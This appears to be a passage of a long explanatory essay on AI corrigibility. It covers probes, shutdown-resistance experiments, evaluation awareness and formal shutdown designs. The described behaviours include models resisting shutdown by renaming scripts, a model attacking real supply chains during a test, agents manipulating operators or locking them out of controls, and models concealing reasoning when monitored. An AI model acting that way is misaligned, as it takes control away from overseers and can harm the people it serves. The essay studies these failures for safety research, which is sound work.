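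Farquhar and colleagues say the probe in the movie experiment might track Alice's opinion, or only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the one in the sentence about Alice. They expect that better unsupervised methods would avoid distractions like "Banana" but could still fail to distinguish the model's knowledge from its representation of someone else's beliefs. Representing what many different people think helps a model predict internet text.

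A follow-up, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), traces the problem to an assumption in the original method. Before training the probe, the method removes the most obvious difference between paired prompts, which is that one ends in "yes" and the other in "no". It then relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge, which may not be the case.

At least three features would obey the rule equally well when the question is about the operators' wish. Suppose that on one night there is a 0.9 probability that the engineers want a halt, a 0.9 probability that they would deny it, and a 0.9 probability that they would seem content to an onlooker. A probe for any of these features would give a pair of probabilities that add up to 1, with the same loss of 0.01. The method would find whichever feature was most prominent in the activations, and in an agent that forecasts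 messages, that might well be what the engineers are about to say.

Burns has suggested that features of this kind may be few enough to list and check one by one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because a model can represent a very large number of features. Ordinary probes trained on labels worked well in their experiments. But they point out that such probes need accurate labels, and that nobody has a well-defined way to distinguish what a model knows from what people think it knows.

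### Reading activations in words

A probe answers one question. A language model trained to answer many questions about another model's activations, in ordinary language, would be a reporter in Christiano and colleagues' sense. It could still be an observer simulator, which only forms its own judgment from the agent's messages instead of reporting what the agent believes.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) shows how to check for this kind of shortcut. It examines a task in which models predict which of two conflicting beliefs will dominate their own processing. Earlier researchers had taken success at this task as a sign that models monitor their internal states. The paper trained simple classifiers that saw only the names involved in each conflict, as they enter the network and before it processes the context. These classifiers did as well as the models or better, so the models may have been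 judging from the names, perhaps from how common each one is, without consulting their internal states.

The earlier researchers had also injected one of the names into the activations and found that the model's predictions moved in the expected direction. *Can LLMs Introspect?* replies that this would happen if the model were computing its answer from the names, since the injection changes those names.

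The hospital's designer could use the same check by giving a separate model the message thread, without the agent's activations, and asking it whether the engineers want a halt. If the separate model did as well as the reporter, the reporter's accuracy would not be evidence that it used the agent's belief. To provide that evidence, the reporter would have to do better than the separate model on nights when the thread alone was misleading.

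### Which instruction did the operators mean?

In behavioral experiments, researchers start by observing what a model does when someone tries to stop it. Some models resisted shutdown in the math-problem tests that Schlatter and colleagues ran for Palisade Research. These models might have misunderstood what their operators wanted, or understood and carried on anyway.

Models' responses to different instructions give some clues about what they believe people want. Thorstad reports that telling models to comply with a shutdown cut resistance to 0% in OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% in its o3, but only to 72% in xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the instructions made clear that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, but only 2% of the time when they said that the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

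GPT-5 and o3 may simply have been unsure which of two instructions mattered more. That explanation is less convincing for Grok 4's 67% rate of resistance, because by then the operators had stated their wish plainly. Grok 4 may have discounted the statement, or it may have understood the wish and given it little weight, and the rate of resistance is the same in either case.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the question in more detail using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers built a similar environment and ran 1,000 episodes with each version of the instructions. They counted the model as complying only if it requested the next task immediately after the shutdown warning, which triggered the shutdown.

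| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over all other instructions, and it should keep calling for the next task | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the request comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

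The strict definition makes the 7% look worse than it is. Gemini often tried to submit its answers early or save them before the shutdown, and the researchers counted both as failures. Sometimes it issued no command because it thought doing nothing was how to accept a shutdown. In those episodes, the model seems to have understood what its operators wanted but chosen the wrong way to do it. In other episodes, it tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the permission to run it, which is much harder to excuse.

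Gemini's written reasoning helps explain the failures. Whenever it didn't comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least avoid losing its progress. It also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. A second copy of Gemini, acting as a judge, found this suspicion in 33% of the failures without an advance warning and 89% of those with one. When it suspected this, Gemini was guessing that the researchers had a third possible wish, to see whether it could solve the problems despite the shutdown.

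Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the behavior better than a drive for self-preservation, though the model may also have a mild preference for survival. A reader of the analysis disagreed, arguing that the model recognizes that avoiding shutdown helps with its task but cares more about following explicit instructions. If so, clear instructions would keep the model from acting on this reasoning, but the reasoning would remain. The reply was that the model only needs to be trying to finish its task, and that a general tendency to avoid shutdown is possible but adds nothing to the explanation.

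The two accounts differ over what the model believed its operators wanted. If it found the instructions ambiguous, it didn't know its operators wanted it to stop, but if it was weighing its task against their instructions, it may have known. Making the instructions clearer can't show which account is right, because it tells the model more about what the operators want and also gives it a stronger order to obey.

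The same is true of a small replication by a participant in a one-week research sprint run by BlueDot, an organization that teaches courses on AI safety. OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's own larger sample. With instructions modeled on Google DeepMind's, it never resisted in 100 runs, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

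According to BlueDot's account, Palisade also saw more resistance when the instruction to allow a shutdown was in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) than when it was in the user's message. The operators' stated wish was the same in both places. Models may take a user's message as better evidence of what people want at that moment, or they may just follow it more closely.

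Thorstad adds that the tests used a single task in which nobody could come to serious harm, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. The tests are also limited as evidence on the human-simulator problem, because the operators always announced the shutdown and the models never had to infer what they wanted from their behavior. The blackmail experiment with Claude 4 did require an inference, but it was easy to make.

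### Text about a shutdown

Asking a model whether it would let people shut it down takes much less work than building an environment to test it. Wentworth objects that researchers who ask often misdescribe what they have found. If the model answers yes, they have shown only that it says it would accept a shutdown. A psychologist who asks people how often they have done something should likewise report the answers as what people say they have done.

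One reply is that the answer is still evidence, since a model that answers that it would allow a shutdown is presumably more likely to allow one than a model that answers that it wouldn't, even if the difference is small. Another is that when a larger system carries out whatever the model writes, the text determines what the system does. Wentworth expects such a system to fail for a different reason. It may consist of many processes with separate goals, including a process that monitors the computing power for some long calculation. That process could detect that it was about to lose its servers and rent new ones, whatever the main model had written about accepting a shutdown.

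The objection applies equally to questions about the operators. The part of the system that writes "They want me to stop" may not be the part that decides what to do next. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through their software supply chain during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently went ahead with the attack even in situations where it said, when they asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people.

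In its reasoning during the attacks, the model often claimed, on invalid grounds, that the targets were part of the simulation. Asking the question may therefore have put the model in a different state from when it acted, or the model may have held the same belief both times and disregarded it while attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. For an agent that has to stop when its operators want it to, a reporter should read the state the agent is acting from, not the state produced by a separate interview.

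### Models that suspect a test

Models now often suspect that they are being tested, which complicates all these experiments. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before their release. In 96% of episodes in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

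A model can consider that it may be in a test without concluding that it is, or without acting on that conclusion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a figure published by Anthropic that comes closer to measuring whether models act on it. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. In 43% of them the score was at least 6, which meant that the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figures for three of Anthropic's earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or by how much.

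A model that suspects it is being tested may try to work out what the researchers want rather than what its operators want. Suppose researchers invent two engineers, write their messages, and ask a model whether the engineers want it to stop. The engineers in the story may want it to stop, while the researchers want to see what it does. If the model suspects a test and answers "Yes, they want me to stop," it could be stating a belief about the engineers or guessing the answer the researchers hope for.

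Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to what a model believes people want. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The models AISI had tested before could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents write much less reasoning when they know they are being monitored. Google DeepMind could explain Gemini's failures largely because Gemini wrote down what it was trying to do, and a later model might not.

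### An experiment that would separate the reporters

The experiments above leave out the decisive case, in which a model can infer a wish that its operators don't state and an onlooker wouldn't see. Researchers could create that case in a laboratory, using real people with real money at stake.

Pairs of participants would supervise an agent that sorts records, over many sessions. At the start of each session, the researchers would privately promise each participant a bonus either if the job stops early or if it finishes. They would then know what each participant wants without asking, so the key labels would not depend on anyone's answers. In some sessions, they would also pay a participant to stay on good terms with a partner who wants the opposite, which would give her a reason to hide what she wants. In the last five minutes, each participant would have a turn alone at the controls.

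The agent's predictor would learn to forecast messages and actions from the whole history of sessions, but would never see the bonuses. Paid onlookers would read only the current session's messages. The researchers would first have to check that the predictor has knowledge to elicit, by testing whether it forecasts which participants will stop the job when alone clearly better than the onlookers do. If it doesn't, a reporter that answers "no" when a participant wants a halt may be accurately reporting what the agent believes.

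The reporter would train only on sessions in which the wish, the spoken answer and the onlookers' conclusion agree. All three kinds of reporter would then fit the training data. The test would use four kinds of session in which they come apart:

| Test session | Direct translator | Answer simulator | Observer simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants a halt and would say so, but her messages don't show it | Yes | Yes | No |
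| She wants a halt and would deny it, and her messages don't show it | Yes | No | No |
| She is content but would ask for a halt to please her partner, and her messages don't show it | No | Yes | No |
| She is content and would say so, but her short messages look like worry | No | No | Yes |

Each reporter gives a different pattern of answers across the four rows. The other experiments lack the case in the second row. The researchers should report the four rows separately, because a single accuracy score could hide an answer simulator's failures. If 30 sessions in an ordinary sample of 1,000 came from the second and third rows, and the other 970 raised no difficulty, the simulator would get all 30 wrong and still be right 97% of the time.

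Some further sessions would test for shortcuts. The researchers might occasionally require participants to stop the job regardless of their bonus, to catch a reporter that predicts what participants will do instead of what they want. Adding irrelevant patterns, like Farquhar and colleagues' "Banana" and "Shed", would show whether the reporter had learned to track a prominent feature instead of the wish. Giving a separate model only the messages would show how much the reporter's success depended on the agent's activations. The researchers should also train the reporter several times from different random starting values, because those values alone determined whether some probes learned Alice's opinion. Evaluation-Conditioned Training also gave results that varied between runs.

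None of the four rows would rule out a reporter that predicts what a participant would tell a researcher in confidence. Such a reporter gives the same answers as a direct translator, as long as what participants say in confidence is accurate. The researchers could try to tell the two apart by altering the predictor's activations, as Zhu and colleagues did with characters' beliefs. If changing the feature that the reporter reads also changes the predictor's forecast of what the participant does when alone, the feature is at least part of how the predictor models her behavior. Changing a feature that represents only what she would tell the researcher should not affect that forecast.

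An easier version could use written stories like Noor's, with the characters' wishes left unstated. The model would read a long history in which one engineer asks for a backup whenever she wants a job stopped, and the onlooker would read only the last page. But an author can plant only clues that the author understands, and a patient person who read the whole history could find them too. The story version would test what happens when the agent has *seen* more than the onlooker. Testing an agent that can *infer* more from the same material requires clues that people miss even when they read all of it, such as faint patterns across thousands of real messages.

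Real participants would also help with models that suspect a test. The model might correctly conclude that it was in an experiment, but the participants would still either want it to stop or not, so there would be a true answer for the reporter to give. Suspicion could still affect the reporter's answers, especially if its training had taught it what researchers like to hear. The researchers could measure this by telling the agent in some sessions that nobody will read the reporter's answers, and comparing those answers with the ones from other sessions.

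## What would an honest report do for safe shutdown?

Suppose an experiment like that one succeeded, and the hospital now has a direct translator that can report at any moment what the agent believes about the engineers' wish to stop it. The hospital could use these reports as an alarm, with people reading them before deciding what to do. Or the designer could make the wish itself the shutdown trigger in the agent's goals, so that the agent stops by itself.

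An alarm about the current wish can be useful even though the engineers usually know what they want, because each can learn from it what the other wants. On the night of the polite reply, both want a halt but both write "carry on", and a report of 0.90 would clear up the misunderstanding. On the night of the blocked order, a duty manager could learn from the report that something had gone wrong with the engineers' messages. In either case, the report helps only if someone is awake, believes it and has time to act on it.

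A trigger needs no reader, but it gives the agent a stake in what the engineers want.

### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

Utility indifference is an attempt to remove an AI's stake in whether it is shut down. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI could respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so Armstrong looked for a way to make it indifferent to the detonation.

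Soares and colleagues studied a version in which the agent takes an action *a*, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. *N* is the value of its ordinary work, and *S* is a score that rewards shutting down. The agent maximizes *N* if nobody presses the button and *S* + *f*(*a*) if someone does, where

*f*(*a*) = E[*N* given no press, after *a*] − E[*S* given a press, after *a*]

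and E means the expected value. An agent that expects 10 from its work and 4 from an obedient shutdown receives 10 − 4 = 6 in compensation. Both outcomes are then worth 10, so it would pay nothing to make a press more or less likely. The compensation is the same whatever the agent does after a press, so shutting down is still its best choice.

To make the wish the trigger, we can replace the press with *W*:

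*f*(*a*) = E[*N* given *W* = 0, after *a*] − E[*S* given *W* = 1, after *a*]

The agent can observe whether a shutdown button has been pressed, but it has to infer whether the engineers want it to stop. Suppose that shutting down is worth 4 if they want a halt, continuing is worth 10 if they don't, and the wrong choice is worth 0 in either case. If *p* is the agent's probability that they want a halt, it shuts down only when 4*p* is greater than 10(1 − *p*), which means *p* must exceed about 0.71. Raising the 4 to 40 would lower the threshold to 0.2. The designer therefore has to decide how sure the agent must be before it shuts down, which isn't necessary when shutdown depends on a button press.

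This uncertainty also gives the agent a reason to avoid learning what the engineers want. Because of the compensation, it chooses its first action to maximize the value of its work on nights when the engineers are content. On those nights, evidence about their wishes can only make it stop by mistake. Suppose it starts with *p* = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.71, and that reading the messages would make it stop on one in ten of those nights. Reading them is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and ignoring them is worth 10. So the agent ignores them and carries on every night, and its reporter honestly answers "20%".

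Soares and colleagues found that the agent may also try to "manage the news". In their example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin has an expected value of 5. Building a small arm that presses the button on tails raises the expected value to 10, because the button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, and the compensation makes a press worth just as much. An agent at the hospital could do the same by frightening the engineers into wanting to stop it whenever the job went badly by the agent's standards.

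When the job was going well, the agent would also have a reason to keep its engineers from wanting to halt it. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might try to modify its programmers. To prevent a shutdown triggered by the engineers' wish, it would have to change their minds, whereas with a button it could tamper with the wiring.

The subtraction in the formula also leaves the agent with no reason to keep shutdown safe, or to make the programs it writes stop when it shuts down. If a careless change reduces the value of a shutdown from 4 to 1, the compensation rises from 6 to 9, and the agent still gets 10. A later article, also called *Utility indifference*, criticizes a similar formula, citing the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

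### Two subagents that take the answer for granted

Wentworth and David Lorell proposed a different design that relies on interventions. To *intervene* on a variable in a causal model is to set its value by hand, ignoring its usual causes but keeping its effects. Setting the button to "pressed" is written do(button = pressed). Learning that nobody pressed the button is evidence that nothing alarming happened, but setting it to "unpressed" in the model provides no such evidence. The agent therefore no longer has a use for the arm in the coin example, because the chance of heads stays at 50% whether or not it builds the arm.

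Wentworth and Lorell's agent contains two subagents. One values ordinary work and plans under the intervention do(button = unpressed), while the other values shutdown and plans under do(button = pressed). If either vetoes an action, the agent takes a default action instead. Each subagent is certain that the button will be in the state it plans for, so both agree to give control to whichever turns out to be right. The shutdown subagent would veto helper programs that ignore the button if they left it worse off than the default. Neither subagent sees a reason to influence the button, although Wentworth and Lorell are less confident of this because bets with outside agents might provide one.

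With the wish in place of the button, the subagents would maximize

work subagent: E[*N* given do(*W* = 0), observations]

shutdown subagent: E[*S* given do(*W* = 1), observations]

The closest published idea is in *Stop button*, which scores an AI on how reliably it stops in a world where people want to press the button and how well it works in a world where they don't. The AI simulates these worlds by running its model while constantly resetting a variable for what people want.

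Setting the engineers' wish to 1 means imagining that they want a halt whatever they have seen. They ask for backups and try the control panel as usual, but nothing the agent tells them changes their minds. This differs from learning what they want. Suppose, as an invented example, that an alarming log appears on 30% of nights, and the engineers want a halt on 90% of those nights and 10% of the others. They are then content on 66% of nights, and learning that they are content lowers the chance of an alarming log from 30% to about 5%. Setting their wish to 0, written do(*W* = 0), leaves that chance at 30%.

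People normally want things for reasons, so an engineer who wanted to stop an AI for no reason might behave strangely. *Stop button* points out that an AI trained on such behavior might let people stop it only if they behaved the same way. It suggests modeling people separately from the physical world, so that designers can swap in a person with a different wish. A direct translator would show that the wish can be read from the agent's model, but not that anyone can change it separately from the rest of the model.

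Anyone can see whether the button is down, but the agent never observes *W*, so the reporter would also have to settle which subagent won the bet. This arrangement gives better incentives than utility indifference does. The work subagent wants fewer false reports of a wish to halt, and the shutdown subagent wants fewer missed wishes, so each has a reason to veto changes that would make the reporter less accurate in the other's favor.

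Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their agent has no reason to keep the button working or protect its operators. Neither subagent would particularly care if the agent killed the operators as a side effect. A reader added that both subagents might want to lock the button away from people, since they care a lot about its state but don't believe that people determine it.

The same objection applies to *W*, one step earlier. Both subagents treat the wish as fixed whatever the engineers see, so neither has a reason to keep the dashboard accurate or mention the missing allergy entries. The shutdown subagent wants the reporter to be able to read the engineers, which may give it a reason to keep them alive, but not to keep them able to act. It could lock them out of the control panel without losing anything. *Stop button* reaches a similar conclusion about its own design, which might keep people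 alive in terrible conditions because dead people can't reveal what they want.

*Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* suggests rewarding the AI for a causal connection between what people want and what happens. The AI would then have a reason to ensure that the engineers' wishes continue to affect what happens, but it would still have no reason to keep the engineers well informed.

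A commenter on *Stop button* doubted that the AI would respect a wish to stop it that arose in the ordinary way. In the commenter's example, the AI doesn't try to scare people into stopping it, because it disregards any wish it has caused. When its plans later horrify people and they want to stop it, it disregards that wish too and locks the doors. The reply was that setting a wish to the value it already has changes nothing, so an AI trained to obey people whose wish the designers set should also obey people who formed the same wish themselves. The commenter still worried that a capable AI would notice, once in use, that nobody was setting wishes any more.

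### Honesty about a wish that the agent can change

On the night the engineers changed their minds, the reporter stayed honest while the agent talked them out of a halt. An agent without compensation has an incentive to do this on other nights too. Suppose it gets 10 for finishing its work and 4 for shutting down. After a plain summary of the night's events, there would be a 60% chance that the engineers wanted a halt. After a soothing one, the chance would be 10%. The two summaries are worth

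plain: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4

soothing: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4

The agent sends the soothing summary, and its reporter honestly answers 10%.

Thornley proves that, under some innocuous-looking conditions, agents that prefer their shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. The more patient they are, the more they will give up to do so. The reasoning should also apply to operators' wish to stop an agent, because it depends on how the agent's actions change the chance of a shutdown. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a related risk in agents that learn their values, since an agent that updates its values from new information is also selecting its future values.

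Soares and colleagues object to penalizing manipulation because the agent would then search for ways to influence people that don't meet the penalty's definition of manipulation. They think it is a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if we expect the search to fail.

If the agent answered separately for each action, as on the night of the undecided step, the designer could see this influence before the agent sent anything. The agent would answer 60% if it sent the plain summary and 10% if it sent the soothing one. The designer would still have to find out whether the soothing summary works by misleading the engineers or by explaining something they had misunderstood.

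### Two plans out of a thousand

A reporter can also be honest and wrong, because the agent's own beliefs can be wrong. Suppose the agent considers 1,000 plans for moving the records, and the engineers would stop 100 of them if they were informed. The reporter flags 98 of those and none of the others, which leaves 902 unflagged plans, including two that it missed. If the agent picked one of the 902 at random, the chance of a bad plan would be

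2 / 902 ≈ 0.2%

But a planner picks the plan with the highest score, and the plans that engineers would object to may score well for the very reason that they cut corners. If each of them is fifty times as likely as a harmless plan to come out on top, the chance of choosing a bad one is

(2 × 50) / (2 × 50 + 900) = 10%

The reporter catches 98% of the 100 objectionable plans in every case. But if all 100 outscore the other 900 plans, the planner is certain to choose one of the two that the reporter missed.

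None of this requires the planner to know about the reporter. If the planner loses points for flagged plans and can revise them, it has a reason to look for more plans like the two that the reporter missed, the search Soares and colleagues warn against. The hospital could choose at random among all the unflagged plans that are good enough, though this would sacrifice some speed. It could also have people examine the winning plan closely, since checking one plan is much less work than checking 1,000.

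### When the agent knows something the operators don't

Even an agent that shares its operators' goals may not wait for their permission. In a model called the off-switch game, an AI can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The AI and the person receive the same payoff, and if the person is rational and knows everything the AI knows, the AI never loses by waiting. A later paper, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025), studies what happens when each side knows something the other doesn't.

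In one of their examples, a woman wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows whether the code it has written suits old or new systems. The four combinations are equally likely. Doing nothing is worth 0, and running the code is worth the following:

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
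| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, she has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 she expects (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 and refuses. On version 2.0 she expects (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2 and agrees. The average payoff is 1. They do better if the AI runs legacy code immediately and waits only with modern code, which gives

(3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75

The best policy thus has a well-meaning AI bypass a rational person half the time.

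The AI can fix this by telling her which code it has written. She can then approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average payoff of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI able to communicate everything it has observed can always wait without reducing the payoff. But more limited communication, or giving the person more information, can make it wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always waits if she knows only the first digit of the version number. If she knows the whole number, the AI runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

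A report about her wish would not help in the original game. The AI doesn't know which version she has, so whichever type of code it has written, there is a 50% chance that she would stop it if she knew the type. The answer "There is a 50% chance that you would object if you knew what I know" would be honest in both cases, but she would learn nothing from it. Telling her the type of code, as in "This code is for new systems," raises the average payoff from 1 to 2. Operators may therefore need the facts behind an informed wish more than the agent's estimate of the wish.

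### Learning what people want, then carrying on

Another approach makes the agent uncertain about what people value, so that it treats an attempt to stop it as evidence that it is making a mistake. One objection, known as *fully updated deference*, is that the agent will eventually have little left to learn from being stopped.

Suppose an action is worth 10 if people want it and −10 if they don't, in which case they will veto it. An agent that is 70% sure people want it expects 4 from acting and 7 from waiting for their decision. Once it is 99% sure, it expects 9.8 from acting and 9.9 from waiting. If waiting reduces the value by 0.2, the agent no longer waits. It might be wrong about what people value, and their attempts to stop it would no longer be enough to change its mind.

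*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. The AI can do better by refusing shutdown, finding out that people like red, and then making red paperclips, even though its uncertainty about the color seems to give it a reason to accept shutdown.

The article includes a debate with Stuart Russell, whose center at Berkeley developed the approach. Russell replied that an AI would become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had ruled out the true one from the start. If its goal were only 0.1% off, people would still get 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. An AI that was still uncertain would act cautiously and ask permission. Yudkowsky answered that an AI can stop deferring while still uncertain, once it would lose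 more than it gained by gathering further evidence. It can also foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. He also expects any learning rule people now know how to write down to end up far from human values.

According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, the disagreement depends on whether the AI could acquire a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. A direct translator would not settle that, because an agent can honestly report that its operators want it to stop and still think it knows better. The objection matters most when the operators' informed wish triggers shutdown, since the agent then has to judge what they would want if they knew more. If their current wish is the trigger, the agent has to stop even when it thinks the operators are mistaken.

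### Ranking obedience above truth

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, avoids relying on the agent's view of what is best by giving it five separate goals in strict order of priority:

1. wait for human approval
2. keep the off switch usable
3. say only true things
4. avoid side effects that close off future options
5. do the task well

Each goal has a weight large enough that the agent won't sacrifice it for lower-ranked goals. Weights of 8, 6, 4, 3 and 1 would satisfy the conditions if scores for the task run from −1 to 1 and the side-effect penalty is either 0 or −1. Acting without approval changes the top goal's score from +1 to −1, which lowers the weighted total by 16. The most the agent could gain from truthfulness, side effects and the task together is 8 + 3 + 2 = 13. Lying lowers the total by 8, and the agent could gain at most 5 from side effects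 and the task.

Nayebi proves that an ideal agent of this kind always waits, whatever each side knows. In the file-deletion example, it would wait even though bypassing the woman would earn it 1.75. Waiting would earn it 1, or 2 if it told her which code it had written.

The truthfulness goal does not guarantee that the agent would tell her. The agent gets a full score if everything it says is true, so silence scores as well as a complete report. The goal also rewards truth rather than honesty. A message counts as true if it follows from the state of the world and the agent's observations, so an agent that sincerely but wrongly says that the engineers want a halt loses points, and saying nothing about their wishes would be safer. If designers have to train this goal on examples, someone must judge which statements about wishes are true, which brings back the problem of labels. Nayebi leaves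 the question of how to learn the goals in practice to future work.

Waiting for approval also means acting on the engineers' reply. On the night of the polite reply, they would approve the next step although neither wants it. Nayebi shows that the design benefits people on average if they switch the agent off whenever their information suggests they should, and if an immediate shutdown would do no harm on average. These two engineers don't meet the first condition.

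### A wish that is easy to predict

Paul Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, doubts that an agent would need to understand people very well to be safe to correct. He argues that even a rough model of people is enough to tell that someone who presses a robot's off button wants it to stop, and that people don't want it to lie to them. An agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences would turn off because the overseer prefers it, without any carefully balanced compensation. Such predictions should improve as agents become more capable, and designers would see plenty of evidence about them long before the agents became dangerous.

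If this is right, much of the difficulty disappears. The engineers' wish for the button to work is the same every night, everybody knows about it, and the engineers would readily confirm it. A direct translator, an observer simulator and an answer simulator would therefore all report it correctly. An agent that acted on this standing wish would make sure the order got through on the night it was blocked, and would not lie about the allergy entries on the night the engineers changed their minds. It might still miss what they wanted on the night of the polite reply, when nobody gives an order.

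One version of Christiano's proposal deliberately uses something like an answer simulator. Before acting, the agent predicts how its overseer would answer "How happy would you be if I did this?" If it is considering an action because the action is manipulative, it should easily predict that the overseer would object. The agent is predicting the overseer's opinion from before the manipulation, so it gains nothing by changing that opinion later.

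Christiano also claims that an agent doesn't have to get people's preferences exactly right. An agent that knows them approximately also knows that people want the approximation improved, so it should help them improve it. By contrast, an agent that accepts correction only because it serves the overseer's long-term values could turn against the overseer over a slight difference in those values.

The argument assumes that the agent is trying to do what its overseer prefers. Predicting that people want the button to work is easy, but an agent with other goals could use the same prediction to decide when to disable it. Christiano sets aside failures in unfamiliar situations, and says that learned corrigibility would not protect against them. Even so, the argument means that a designer who wants to build the engineers' momentary wishes into the agent should explain what this adds to an agent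 that reliably respects the button and tells the truth.

### The wish, the button, or either

An honest report would help in cases where operators want the agent to stop but don't manage to order it to. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* describes a design in which the AI responds only to the button itself. The AI would ignore a hand moving toward the button and, if someone left the button on the floor, wouldn't avoid standing on it. An agent that acted on its operators' wish to stop it could stop as soon as it understood why the hand was moving.

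Suppose the engineers want a halt on 50 nights out of 1,000 (the numbers are invented). Their order reaches the agent on 40 of those nights, and an accidental order reaches it on 5 others. The agent recognizes their wish on 47 of the 50 nights, and wrongly believes they want a halt on 2% of the remaining 950. If the two kinds of error are independent, the results are:

| The agent stops when | Wishes to halt that it misses | Unwanted stops |
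|---|---|---|
| It receives an order | 10 | 5 |
| It believes the engineers want a halt | 3 | 19 |
| Either is true | About 1 | About 24 |

An agent that acts only on what it believes its operators wish will miss fewer wishes than one that acts only on orders, but its mistakes are more serious. On two or three of the 40 nights when the engineers gave an order and meant it, the agent would believe they were content and carry on. An operator who had just pressed a stop button would find that alarming and have no obvious next step. Thornley also argues for keeping a button because an agent may go on serving what people used to want.

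Stopping on either signal avoids this, because the agent's belief can add a stop but never cancel one. But the two signals' errors may not be independent. An engineer who hides her wish from her colleague gives no order and may also be harder for the agent to read, and then the combination would miss more than one night. The agent would also have two signals to influence instead of one.

Unwanted stops can do harm too. Soares and colleagues point out that safe shutdown is hard to define for an agent halfway through a construction project, since abruptly releasing the heavy machinery could endanger people nearby. Stopping with half of a hospital's records in each database poses a similar problem. The agent could therefore obey an order at once, but respond to a suspected wish by pausing at a safe point and asking each engineer privately. Most of the 19 false alarms would then delay the work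 by a few minutes. On the night of the hidden fault, when the engineers have neither ordered a stop nor wished for one, the agent would help more by telling them that the new database is cutting off allergy entries.
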